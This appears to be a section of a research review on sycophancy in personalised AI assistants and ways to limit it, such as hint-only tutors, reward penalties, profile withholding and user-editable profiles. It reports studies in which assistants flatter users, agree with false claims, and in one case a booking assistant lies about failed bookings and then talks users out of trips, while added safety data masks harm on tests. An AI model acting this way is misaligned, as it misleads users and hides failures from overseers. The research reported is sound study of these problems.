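### Limiting what the system adapts

The trial in Turkey also tested a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers. Students who used it did no better or worse on the exam than those with textbooks, so limiting the chatbot to hints removed the 17 percent loss. Teachers had to write its instructions and supply the solutions. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a benefit in a later trial. When 1,414 students in that trial explained what they liked about the AI, 14.5 percent of their answers were about saving time and 2 percent were about critical thinking, a category that included getting hints before answers. A system that learned only from such comments might stop giving hints.

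Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies distorted people's judgment about equally whether the tone was warm or neutral. An assistant could therefore adapt its tone to the user, for example by being warm with someone who likes warmth, as long as it still told the user when they were wrong.

Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for agreement just enough to stop sycophancy from rising during training. In the example above, a penalty equal to the gap between the two rewards would keep agreement with false claims at 20 percent. The difficulty is recognising false claims, because penalising all agreement would also lower the reward for agreeing with users who are right.

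A system could also withhold the profile when a question calls for correction, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest. They didn't test this directly, but placing a long, unrelated technical conversation between the profile and the question reduced the profile's effect from 7 points to 3.9. However, withholding the profile would also remove useful facts, such as a medical condition that changes the right advice.

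Adding to or filtering the training data is less reliable. Williams and colleagues added standard safety examples until they made up as much as three quarters of the training data, with little effect on the therapy chatbot's behaviour. The added examples did improve its scores on sycophancy and toxicity tests, which made the harm harder to detect. The researchers also had a language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it backfired with a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings, which started talking users out of the trip instead.

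### Exploration and user control

If an assistant shows a disagreeing answer once in every 20 requests, it can discover that a user no longer wants agreement, though the user will get some less welcome answers. Such random variation helped the review summariser described earlier keep up with a simulated user's changing interests. Exploration only corrects mistaken estimates of what a user chooses, so it doesn't help if optimising for choices is itself the mistake. A user who enjoys flattery will keep rejecting the disagreeing answers, and each rejection will make the assistant more certain that the user prefers agreement.

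Users could also inspect their profile and reset it. This is simplest when the profile is a set of weights on named attributes, since learned base rewards and latent codes would mean little to most users. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities, but reported no evidence on whether such controls reduce sycophancy.

A user who thinks a flattering assistant is objective has no reason to look for a problem. A line in the profile that read "usually prefers to be told they are right" might give them a reason, though they might also leave the line unchanged. Resetting the profile returns the system to its prior, and in a system like PReF the user must then answer another 10 or 20 questions. But the student who has lost patience with hard problems will probably pick the full solutions again.
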